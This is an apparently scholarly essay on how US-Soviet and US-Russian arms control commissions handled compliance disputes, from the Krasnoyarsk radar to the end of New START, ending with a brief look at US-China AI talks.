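The steps that ended the Krasnoyarsk dispute took place outside the commission. In September 1987 the Soviets let a group from the US Congress visit the site. The visitors found an unfinished, shoddily built radar with ordinary windows, no protection against nuclear blast and an outside power supply. It was designed for the low frequencies that suit early warning. These findings counted against the American suspicion that the radar would manage a missile defence in a nuclear war, but they did not support the Soviet claim about satellites,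 and an early-warning radar was still illegal at that site.

The next month the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to construction. The Americans wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations so that construction could not resume.

In August 1988 the two governments met in Geneva for the ABM Treaty's five-year review. The commission had carried out the 1977 review and met for another in 1982. This time Washington sent a delegation under William Burns, the head of the arms control agency, with orders to document the US position but "refrain from entering into negotiations" on compliance. Burns could forward new Soviet proposals to Washington. He was also to tell the Soviets that the review made the commission's second session of the year unnecessary. If they agreed to dismantle the radar on acceptable terms, he could suggest a session that autumn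 to clear up other questions.

The Soviets were more flexible in private. Over lunch, Victor Karpov, who had been the first Soviet Deputy Commissioner, told Burns that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place and would remove everything except its space-tracking functions (State Department's *Editorial Note*). Another American official, Ifft, recalled Karpov offering to tear down the radar "or its equipment, whatever that means" as part of a bargain (Ifft 1988, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). Burns's instructions ruled out a deal that removed only the equipment.

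The review ended without agreement. The United States said that new nuclear arms treaties would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and that it might declare the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). In September, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, brought American officials Gorbachev's proposal to turn the site into a space centre, according to a State Department record. The Americans still insisted on demolition.

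A year later, at a meeting with Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming in September 1989, Shevardnadze agreed to dismantle the whole radar without conditions. On 23 October he reviewed Soviet foreign policy in a speech to the Soviet parliament (Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*). He called the radar "an open violation" of the treaty and compared its size to the Egyptian pyramids, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

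### Could the commission have done better?

One explanation for the failure is that the violation was too clear and too valuable for talks to resolve. The commission usually settled a doubt when one side explained itself convincingly or quietly changed its conduct. The Soviets had no honest explanation that would have made the radar legal, and they could not quietly give up a building that size. Starodubov also refused to halt construction in 1983, before the first public report and two years before the agencies recommended that Ellis avoid technical discussion, so a more patient American approach would probably have met the same refusal.

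But talks helped end the dispute once they involved more than the radar. Gorbachev wanted new arms treaties, and the Americans said he could not have them while the radar stood. Ellis, in the commission, could not offer or withhold a treaty. Both houses of Congress had also voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation, and President George H. W. Bush's administration later credited those votes with helping persuade Moscow. The change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered more than any of this, since the Soviets had refused for six years to do what they finally agreed to in Wyoming.

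A second explanation is that both governments had stopped using the commission to settle disputes. This fits the smaller disputes better. Washington avoided defining "rapid", did not want Ellis to pursue the SS-25 and could not agree on how to answer the Soviet offer on submarines. Moscow encrypted data that might have supported its arguments and used the commission to defend an account of Krasnoyarsk that at least one Soviet official knew was wrong. The June 1985 agreement shows that the two components could still do useful work when their governments let them.

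The radar also made the smaller disputes harder to settle. Under one set of instructions proposed in October 1985, Ellis was to tell the Soviets that such a blatant violation justified American suspicion of their other missile-defence activities, even the ambiguous ones, and that it was now up to them to prove they were complying.

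## Later commissions built on the same pattern

While the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing, the two governments began setting up new commissions much like the old one. Arms treaties of 1987, 1991 and 2010 each created a private joint body that could act only by consent. These treaties also let inspectors visit missile bases, which the SALT agreements had not. The original commission continued until 2002, by which time five countries were sending officials to it.

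### The commission's last decade

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its missile-defence network was left spread across several countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ukraine had two early-warning radars, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan had one each, and the test range for interceptors was in Kazakhstan. If Russia alone inherited the ABM Treaty, these radars would no longer be on the edge of their owner's territory, and Russia could not legally transfer them to the countries they were in. Russia therefore wanted some of its neighbours to join the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine reportedly saw membership as a mark of their independence.

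All three joined the commission's work in 1993, according to a closing statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Besides the succession, the commission had to decide which missile defences the treaty allowed. After Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and American forces in 1991, the United States wanted better defences against short-range missiles. The treaty did not limit such defences, but it banned giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles. It did not specify where that ability began.

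The commission addressed the succession problem with a memorandum that treated the territories of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as one and allowed them a single defended site between them. A radar in Ukraine was therefore once again on the periphery of the combined territory. Latvia and Azerbaijan were not joining, so another clause let Russia keep using the radars there if the host countries agreed.

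Missile defences were harder to settle. In January 1994 Russia proposed limiting interceptors to 3 kilometres per second, and the United States refused because this would have ruled out faster systems its navy and air force were planning, according to NTI. By October 1996 the commission had texts ready on the slower interceptors. Russia would not sign them without an agreement on the faster ones, and the United States cancelled the signing ceremony. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a second agreement in Helsinki in March 1997, and the commission finished the wording that August.

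The five governments signed the whole package in New York on 26 September 1997. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were legal if tests stayed within agreed limits on the speed and range of targets. Faster interceptors were the most disputed, and even with help from two presidents, the commission left each government to judge for itself whether they complied with the treaty. They had to meet the same test limits and could not be based in space, and the governments promised to discuss any doubts later. The United States had already judged its navy's system compliant. According to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*, the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, said at the signing that the work of preventing circumvention was not over.

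None of these agreements took effect. The 1978 agreement on radars had come into force the day the Commissioners initialled it, but the Congress of the 1990s wanted a role in approving the new ones. The Clinton administration argued that the president could decide which countries succeeded the Soviet Union. Many members of Congress replied that the memorandum changed the territory the treaty covered and gave rights to new countries, which made it an amendment. In 1996 the House tried to withhold the commission's funding until the president promised to submit the agreements to the Senate. The final law withheld it only until he sent a legal analysis. The Senate then made submission a condition of approving an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe, and Clinton accepted because he did not have the votes to defeat it.

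He said he would submit the package once the Russian parliament approved another treaty, START II. The parliament did so in April 2000, but he never submitted the package, according to a later Congressional Research Service briefing.

Some senators who supported the ABM Treaty also wanted a vote, to protect the Senate's powers. Other senators hoped to use the vote to end the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* argued that the treaty was no longer in force and that the United States had admitted the four successor states to the commission only as observers. SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*, a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the four states kept attending anyway.

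By then the United States wanted a defence of its whole territory. Clinton's officials proposed amendments to the ABM Treaty in separate talks with Russia, which opposed them. President George W. Bush preferred to leave the treaty. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group found that planned tests could break it, partly because they would use ABM radars and other radars together. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The treaty ended six months later, and the commission lost its charter, Article XIII. This happened because the United States no longer wanted the limits the commission oversaw, not because the commission's talks had broken down.

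### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

Three later commissions worked alongside inspectors for at least part of their lives:

| Commission | Treaty | Treaty in force | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Until 2001 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START I | 1994–2009 | Throughout |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | 2011–2026 | Until March 2020 |

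The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. If either side asked, the two would meet in the treaty's Special Verification Commission to resolve compliance questions and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. The commission did not have to hold a minimum number of sessions.

For thirteen years, much of the reassurance came from inspectors, who visited declared bases, watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

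In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile in the forbidden range. It did not name the missile, apparently to protect its sources, and the Russians answered that they did not know which one the Americans meant. The commission did not meet until November 2016, and it met again in December 2017. Shortly before the second session, American officials publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. The Russians then acknowledged that it existed but said it could not fly 500 kilometres. They also had complaints, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

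Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. He said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal on its own, because the treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested at longer ranges from fixed launchers. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

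In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The Americans stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell how far a missile flies by looking at it on the ground. They were right, and inspectors would have faced the same problem if the treaty had still provided for inspections. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

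Regular sessions might have brought the dispute to the commission sooner, but they probably would not have settled it. The Americans had already raised it privately in 2013. The best evidence was flight data that Washington did not want to reveal, and by 2017 Russia had deployed a weapon it evidently valued. The treaty's other members, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had taken on Soviet obligations but could not help much because they had no authority to judge the evidence.

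### START I and its fifty-six agreements

START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to require large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could settle compliance questions, agree on improvements, and decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapons. A separate *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, which the U.S. State Department published, set out how the commission operated.

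The treaty itself addressed the 1980s dispute over encrypted test data. It banned almost all encryption of such data and required each side to hand over recordings from its test flights, so neither side had to say which measurements mattered to it.

The treaty also dealt with undefined terms better than SALT I had. Negotiators needed a way to count the warheads on missiles that nobody had built yet, so they set a minimum: 40 percent of a new missile's throw-weight, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounded down. A missile that could carry 1,200 kilograms and had flown with 100-kilogram warheads would count as carrying at least four. If a missile had a "front section of a fundamentally new design", the commission would have to agree on whether the rule applied, according to the treaty text reprinted by Equipo Nizkor, a human-rights group. Until it agreed, the missile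 counted as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner had flight-tested that type. A deadlock therefore could not leave a missile without a warhead count, whereas in the SS-19 dispute the lack of a definition had favoured the side already deploying the missile.

Most of the commission's output concerned the inspections. A U.S. Defense Department list includes agreements on using the C-17 as an inspection aircraft, changing the monitoring equipment at factory gates, and removing the Russian facility Bershet' from the sites open to suspicion-based visits.

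One complaint was about the inspectors' safety. Russia had flown some American inspectors to and from its bases in AN-12 aircraft not fitted out for passengers. In December 1995 the American representative thanked the Russians for their "timely response" and noted assurances, received through diplomatic channels, that they were ending the practice (U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995)). This was an easy case, since Russia had nothing to gain from an unsafe plane. Harder cases lasted longer, and in a 2005 compliance report the State Department said that a significant number of long-standing issues raised in the commission were still unresolved.

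The commission kept working until the end of START. On 21 October 2009, about six weeks before the treaty expired, American and Russian representatives signed the commission's Agreement 56, on how American monitors would end their work at Votkinsk. They signed it alongside the talks on the next treaty, according to a US cable reprinted in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited warheads but had no inspections of its own, and its Bilateral Implementation Commission had much less to do than the commissions before and after it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the commission was "not a negotiating body", so the US and Russian governments would discuss openness about their forces in a separate group led by their foreign and defence ministers (Arms Control Association).

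### New START's commission at work

New START took effect on 5 February 2011, after fourteen months without any inspections of long-range forces. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. According to Defense Daily, the commission's duties included resolving compliance questions, making the treaty more effective, and deciding how the treaty applied to new forms of strategic weapon.

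By March 2022 the commission had met 19 times, according to US figures cited by SIPRI. The two countries had also carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 23,100 notifications about their forces. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, so they used nearly all of their quotas until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

Between 2012 and 2017 the Bilateral Consultative Commission signed seven numbered agreements. Four concerned the exchange of missile-test data, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012), which covered demonstrations of recording and playback equipment. The other three concerned inspectors' tools. One let inspectors use seals to detect tampering with their stored equipment, but only if both countries could buy the sealing equipment commercially. Another required them to remove any radiation detector that turned out to measure more than neutrons, because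 the host wanted them to learn only what the treaty entitled them to know.

The fifth agreement shows how narrow a question about concealment could be. Inspectors count the re-entry vehicles on a missile, but the inspected country can cover the front section to hide the vehicles' design. Russian inspectors needed to know that the cover on an American Trident II was positioned correctly. Under the agreement, the Americans twice measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor in front of the inspectors. The average must be within 3 centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and of 24 centimetres for the other.

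The agreement refers to a demonstration at a submarine base in Georgia in February 2005. START I was still in force then, so the issue had evidently passed from one commission to the next. In the 1970s the Soviets had complained for about six years about the shelters over Minuteman silos, but with an inspector present, the two sides could settle a similar problem with a measuring device.

The two Commissioners signed this agreement in Geneva on 28 February 2014, the day after Russian soldiers seized the parliament building in Crimea. They signed two more in October 2015 and April 2017, while the United States had sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that the treaty's checks built confidence even as relations worsened. The record supports this, though all seven agreements dealt with equipment and procedure.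 None of them settled how the treaty would apply to the new kinds of weapon that Russia was developing. Under Article V, the two sides were supposed to discuss that question in the commission (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2019).

### Cairo and the end of New START

The commission's last session took place in Geneva from 5 to 14 October 2021, its first since the pandemic began, according to Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association. Inspections had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. The United States broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability but still wanted inspections to resume. Russia claimed that American sanctions and visa problems would keep its inspectors out. The State Department answered in August 2022 that nothing prevented them from coming (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*).

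In early November the two governments agreed to hold a session in Cairo, starting on 29 November, to work out how to resume inspections, the sort of practical problem the commission was good at. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control*, American officials could have resolved the travel issues. They had also made the wider strategic dialogue conditional on the treaty working normally again.

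Russia called off the session on 28 November. The American delegation had already arrived in Cairo, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Rogers, Turner, Press Admin on Apparent Russian New START Treaty Violations*. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, gave technical and political reasons, including the war, and insisted it was a postponement and "not a cancellation" (Arms Control Association). A week later he said the meeting had "just been canceled" and that Russia would not propose new dates.

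On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. In March it proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications. Because the commission was required to meet twice a year, the United States could list Russia's absence as a separate violation, but Russia still did not return.

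New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States did not accept. That month Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep observing them (Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

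On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Their declaration did not mention limits or a standing body. It also laid out no steps towards managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

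### Trust and inspections

New START's commission kept working for eight years after the seizure of Crimea, so such a body can survive a serious loss of trust if both governments think they still gain from the treaty's procedures. Russia stopped thinking so in 2022, when it was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was arming, and had little wish to let Americans inspect its missile bases. The United States made a similar judgment about the ABM Treaty in 2001, when its relations with Russia were fairly good, so trust alone doesn't explain when these commissions ended.

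The limits lasted longer than the consultations. After suspending the treaty, Russia kept promising to stay within its limits. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above them during 2024. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, and it could not certify Russia's compliance. As late as December 2024 Russia repeated its promise but declined to discuss the American doubts.

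That report also explains what the inspections had added. Twice a year each side declared its total of deployed warheads and how many were at each base. Inspectors arriving at a base were told how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, then chose one missile to check in person. They could check up to ten missiles a year, so a false declaration risked exposure. Satellites alone could not provide this information. The State Department acknowledged that even with inspections, some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads would have remained.

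Inspections made the commissions' work easier because both sides could start from the same figures and argue about details. They also gave the commissions more to do, since every visit needed aircraft, visas, equipment and rules for using it. But unlike satellite monitoring, inspections require the host government's permission, which Russia refused. Once the visits and data stopped, the United States again had to rely on national technical means to check a limit on warheads, even though satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The SALT negotiators had avoided that problem by limiting silos and submarine tubes instead.

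## Why some questions were settled and others were not

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviet Union six. The table sorts them by how they ended and adds Krasnoyarsk. The outcomes of the first fourteen come from a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its 1979 hearing. The department described each outcome but did not classify it, so the labels are partly judgment.

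| Raised by | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | III-X silos | Information accepted |
| United States | Increased concealment in 1974 | Conduct changed |
| United States | SS-19 missile | Moved to negotiators |
| United States | SA-5 radar | Conduct changed, then rule clarified |
| United States | Inaccurate report on dismantled ABM test launchers | None recorded |
| United States | ABM radar on Kamchatka | Rule clarified |
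| United States | Late dismantling of old missile launchers | Conduct changed |
| United States | Net over a test silo | Conduct changed |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over Minuteman silos | Conduct changed, then rule clarified in SALT II |
| Soviet Union | Old Atlas and Titan I launchers | Moved to negotiators |
| Soviet Union | Radar on Shemya | Information accepted |
| Soviet Union | Privacy of the commission's proceedings | Deadlock |
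| Soviet Union | Dismantling of the Malmstrom ABM site | Information accepted |
| Soviet Union | PAVE PAWS and other American radars | Information given, acceptance unclear |
| United States | Krasnoyarsk radar | Deadlock, until the Soviets gave way outside the commission |

The most common result was a change of conduct, which happened five times. The Soviets made the change in four of those cases. They admitted a breach only once, for dismantling launchers late.

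### Questions about dismantling

Four of the questions, three of them minor, concerned weapons that one side was supposed to have dismantled. The ABM Treaty allowed each country 15 ABM launchers at its test ranges. The Soviets dismantled several extra launchers in 1972 and reported after July 1974 that they had followed the commission's new procedures. The Americans knew this was not true of some launchers and complained, mainly to get accurate reports in future. The Soviets questioned one detail of how the United States had dismantled an unfinished ABM site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and the Americans showed them before-and-after photographs.

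The Soviets also asked about 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. It had sold some of the sites, and Senator Church said that one in his state of Idaho now held pesticides and other poisons. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the issue partly to "keep the scorecard even". Buchheim was more sympathetic, pointing out that some of the launchers were still largely intact and that Americans saw "absolutely nothing wrong with that because we are the good guys". SALT II eventually exempted all 177.

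The late dismantling was more serious. The Soviets were supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers by early 1976 in exchange for new ones on submarines. Before the Americans could raise the matter, the Soviets acknowledged in the commission that they had not finished dismantling 41 of them on time. They expected to finish by 1 June, and they accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the dismantling was complete.

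Graybeal said this was the only clear violation he knew of. The Soviets had breached the commission's procedures, but the CIA had no evidence that they ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Muskie was not sure this distinction mattered much, since the procedures existed to carry out the agreement. The CIA's Howard Stoertz thought the admission had been difficult for the Soviets and that only their top leaders could have authorised it.

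### Gaps in the evidence

Even in this case, the published record does not establish when the Soviets finished. The State Department reported that they met both conditions, which would mean they finished by 1 June. But four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that, according to American intelligence, they had not finished until October. Church read the column aloud. Graybeal replied that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule", and the executive branch deleted what came next. His "eventually" fits Anderson's date a little better than the department's.

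Accounts also conflict over the Atlas and Titan launchers. The department wrote that discussion ended in mid-1975, but Graybeal remembered that the Soviets refused to drop the subject.

The table also relies on one government's account, which the Carter administration published while it was trying to win votes for SALT II. The Soviet arguments appear only in American paraphrase. The department hedged when it reported that the Soviets had accepted an American explanation. It wrote that "we believe" the talks removed their concern about Shemya, and that the Malmstrom question was "apparently" resolved. The senators had a longer, top-secret history of every question, but the committee did not print it. Everard writes that the deletions in official documents leave a student of the commission with only "traces and glimpses" of its work.

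The choice of questions may make the commission look more successful than it was. The Soviets wanted roughly equal time for complaints about American conduct, so they had a reason to raise some that were easy to settle. The Americans never raised some of the allegations against the Soviets. The State Department's report discusses six of these, including a claim that the Soviets had used lasers to blind American satellites in 1975. American analysts concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation doubted this in a 1978 study, citing a trade magazine's report that the energy was at least ten times as intense as that from a fire or a missile launch. If the magazine was right, the Americans had left out a more serious matter than most of those they raised.

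### Did the commission excuse cheating?

The Carter administration slightly overstated the Commission's record. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote in his annual report to Congress that whenever the United States had raised a question, either the activity had stopped or the Soviets had given an acceptable explanation. But the Soviets kept deploying the SS-19, and the Americans accepted it as a light missile in SALT II as part of a wider bargain.

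Others thought the same cases showed a cover-up. In December 1977 Melvin Laird, Nixon's former defence secretary, published "Arms Control: The Russians Are Cheating" in *Reader's Digest*. According to Senator Percy, Laird considered the evidence of repeated and flagrant Soviet violations incontrovertible. Graybeal told Percy that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably", though Graybeal found a more recent article by Laird much more straightforward.

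The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* criticized the quiet talks themselves, arguing that Washington had raised violations in the commission and then, in every case, played down or ignored their consequences. It said that successive administrations had avoided calling anything a violation by interpreting the rules selectively, and so never had to consider leaving the agreements. The study expected this to continue because a government that had worked hard for an arms agreement would be reluctant to give it up over what it could describe as minor breaches.

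One of the study's examples was the Soviet concealment of 1974. The State Department had noted that the covers did not prevent the United States from checking compliance. The study replied that a robber is still guilty if the police catch him in the act. That comparison assumed a broader rule than the two governments had signed, because the Interim Agreement banned only deliberate concealment measures "which impede verification". But the department's answer was incomplete, since a cover could have impeded verification by American satellites without preventing it.

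The critics had a stronger case on the SA-5. The 1978 study reported that the Soviets had carried out more than a dozen of the suspect radar tests before the United States complained, enough to collect the data they wanted. It also suggested that they might have taken down the net over their test silo because they no longer needed it. If so, "conduct changed" is a generous label, because a government could do something doubtful for as long as it was useful, stop when challenged, and keep what it had learned.

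The commission had no penalty for this. Graybeal answered that cheating had other drawbacks: it could delay a weapons programme, add expense, and make the weapon less reliable because its designers could not test it properly, and there was always some risk of getting caught. These drawbacks would matter a lot to a country that wanted to develop a whole new weapon in secret, but much less to one that only wanted a few months of radar data.

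In the 1980s the commission's critics ran the Pentagon. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called it "an Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns. Its defenders increasingly blamed the way governments used it. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the commission as "little known, poorly understood, and centrally important" to the future of strategic arms control, and its subtitle called it a neglected tool. Graybeal returned to the subject with the arms control analyst Michael Krepon in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988), which, as its title suggests, aimed to make the commission work better.

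Everard also puts much of the blame on governments. He found that the commission was particularly active under Carter but "heavily downplayed" during Reagan's first term, when public charges of Soviet cheating made useful talks even harder.

### What the two Commissioners credited

Graybeal and Buchheim both thought privacy had helped produce the results of the 1970s. Another reason, they believed, was that compliance questions quickly reached the top leaders of each country. Graybeal wanted it to remain clear that the commission was the place to raise such questions. Kissinger had also dealt with the Soviets through a private "back channel", and Graybeal thought such contacts should reinforce the commission rather than replace it.

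Buchheim and Graybeal also wanted to keep the agenda narrow. Buchheim said that every question needed some connection to an existing agreement, because simply asking the Soviets what they were doing somewhere "would lead to madness". Gloria Duffy found that both countries kept almost entirely to technical matters, which suggests that they usually followed this advice. Graybeal added that it was a mistake to make settling one question depend on settling another.

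Neither side followed that last piece of advice on the Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work on it if the United States gave up its new radars at Thule and Fylingdales, and the Americans later refused to conclude new arms treaties while the radar stood. The Soviet offer failed, but the American pressure probably helped settle the question. Graybeal's rule made sense for small questions, where a trade could only cause delay, but large ones sometimes needed a trade or a threat that the Commissioners had no authority to make.

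### The argument over privacy

Buchheim thought the privacy rule had contributed substantially to the commission's success by letting the two sides speak candidly, but he acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for conducting foreign relations in the open. He admitted that he had no perfect answer for anyone who found this troubling, but said that governments usually negotiate in private and that the administration kept Congress informed of the results.

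He also thought privacy affected how the Soviets reacted to accusations. He said the word "cheating" came up in the commission's sessions, where the Soviets would tolerate almost any language, but that they "do not take well to it out in the street". They did pay attention to public criticism. On a visit to Moscow, Percy had given Brezhnev an earlier article by Laird and asked for a reply, which he received before leaving the country.

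The rule came under strain before the commission discussed its first compliance question. Shortly before the special session of early 1975, several widely read American publications ran articles about the violations the commission was supposedly going to discuss. The articles cited what they presented as accurate intelligence and tended to conclude that the Soviets were guilty. The Soviets complained to the Americans and seemed most concerned about articles that appeared to have official approval.

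In February 1978 the US government published in the Congressional Record a summary of the questions raised in the commission. The administration had sent the summary to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which had asked about Soviet compliance. In March the Soviets objected to the publication and repeated that the proceedings should be private. The Americans explained why they thought the public needed the information. Neither side changed its position, but the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again by July 1979, when the State Department published an updated version.

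The 1978 report came close to testing Graybeal's view that the privacy rule gave neither Commissioner a veto over the US government. It described what each side had said, though it did not include the commission's minutes, and the Soviets could only protest.

The argument in Washington continued after publication. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 study went through the new report case by case and criticized most of its conclusions. But Muskie pointed out that saying nothing could also do harm, because people were more likely to believe a specific unanswered charge than a general assurance that all was well. Graybeal proposed keeping a question private while the two sides were discussing it, then taking "a second look" at whether to publish the result. He also thought the administration should consider when and how to involve congressional committees.

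In rough outline, the senators held the hearing in secret, the administration removed what it considered classified, and the committee published the rest six weeks later.

The record supports Graybeal's compromise more than it supports strict secrecy. The leaks of 1975 did not stop the two sides from settling most of the questions they took up that year. The Commissioners initialled their agreement on radar testing eight months after the Soviets protested about the 1978 report. Even the Reagan administration's public accusations did not prevent the June 1985 agreement on air-defence radars, which followed two reports to Congress on Soviet violations.

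Privacy probably helped most when a government wanted to back down without appearing to. The Soviets could stop using an SA-5 radar or remove a net without explaining why to anyone outside the commission. Once Washington had formally declared something a violation, stopping it would have looked like admitting guilt.

### Design, cost and political will

The commission settled much less in the 1980s than in the 1970s, although it had the same charter and still met in private and discussed ambiguous situations. This suggests that its design was not the main reason for its earlier success. Even in the 1970s, several results depended on something other than the commission's design. American satellites confirmed what the Soviets had said about the III-X silos, and the SALT II negotiators dealt with the SS-19, the Atlas and Titan launchers and the last of the Minuteman shelters.

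The commission's design still made some difference. The two governments had discussed the III-X silos and the Minuteman shelters through other channels in 1973 without settling either issue, so diplomacy alone had not been enough. The commission also gave them a place to write the detailed rules that came out of the Kamchatka and SA-5 disputes. Ordinary diplomats could have written these rules too, but they would have had to assemble the experts and start again each time.

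How much the accused side would have had to give up is a better guide to the outcomes. In all five cases where a government changed its conduct, the change was minor and didn't require abandoning a weapon it wanted. The Soviets stopped using a radar in a certain way, removed covers and finished dismantling obsolete launchers. The Americans made their shelters smaller and later gave them up. To satisfy the Americans over the SS-19 or Krasnoyarsk, the Soviets would have had to give up a new missile or a huge radar, and in the commission they did neither.

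A militarily important question could still be easy to settle. Graybeal ranked the SA-5 first among the American questions, but the Soviets could end that dispute by switching off a radar during missile tests. Removing the III-X silos would have been expensive, but the Soviets could settle that question without doing so because their explanation of the silos turned out to be true.

However, a question could remain unsettled even when resolving it required little of either side. The Americans had a cheap remedy for the Minuteman shelters by March 1975 but waited almost two years to change them. In 1985 the two sides could have defined "rapid reload" without giving up any launchers, but officials in Washington could not agree on what the term should mean.

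Political will also helped settle questions. Graybeal expected the Soviets to make "a concerted effort" to stop compliance questions from undermining the agreements for as long as they thought SALT served their interests. Their conduct when they fell behind in dismantling old launchers fits this expectation. They volunteered an embarrassing admission of the delay and held back new submarines, when they could have waited for the Americans to complain. Both governments were negotiating SALT II at the time and had a reason to protect the earlier agreements.

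The cases of the 1970s cannot show whether political will or the size of the concessions mattered more, because most of the questions required only small concessions and both governments wanted the treaties. The 1980s are more helpful because relations were bad for part of the decade. The two sides still reached an agreement in June 1985, on a question that required little of either. The Krasnoyarsk dispute required a large concession, and the Soviets gave up the radar only after Gorbachev had decided that he wanted new arms treaties. With so few cases, the evidence that political will matters more when the concessions are large is suggestive at best.

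Political will may also have affected which disputes arose. Graybeal did not believe the Soviets would sign an agreement that they would have to break to get the weapons they wanted. The SS-19 is evidence for his view, since Moscow refused to accept a definition of a heavy missile that would have made it illegal. If both governments usually bargained this way, the commission dealt mostly with small questions because the negotiators had already avoided restricting the largest weapons programmes. Krasnoyarsk was the exception, probably because the Soviets later found it cheaper to break the rule on early-warning radars than to keep it.

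## The US–China AI dialogue and its maritime precedent

The United States and China have no treaty on AI with written limits like those the commission oversaw. By November 2026 they had promised each other talks and an AI incident channel, but had said little in public about how either would work. Their closest equivalent to a standing commission is the military talks held since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea. China has broken off those talks several times over other disputes.

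### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and did not meet again in that format. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with more technical agencies in support. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips.

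According to Geopolitechs, Beijing seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. This difference matters for any standing body, because a government that values talks as a sign of good relations has a reason to suspend them when relations worsen.

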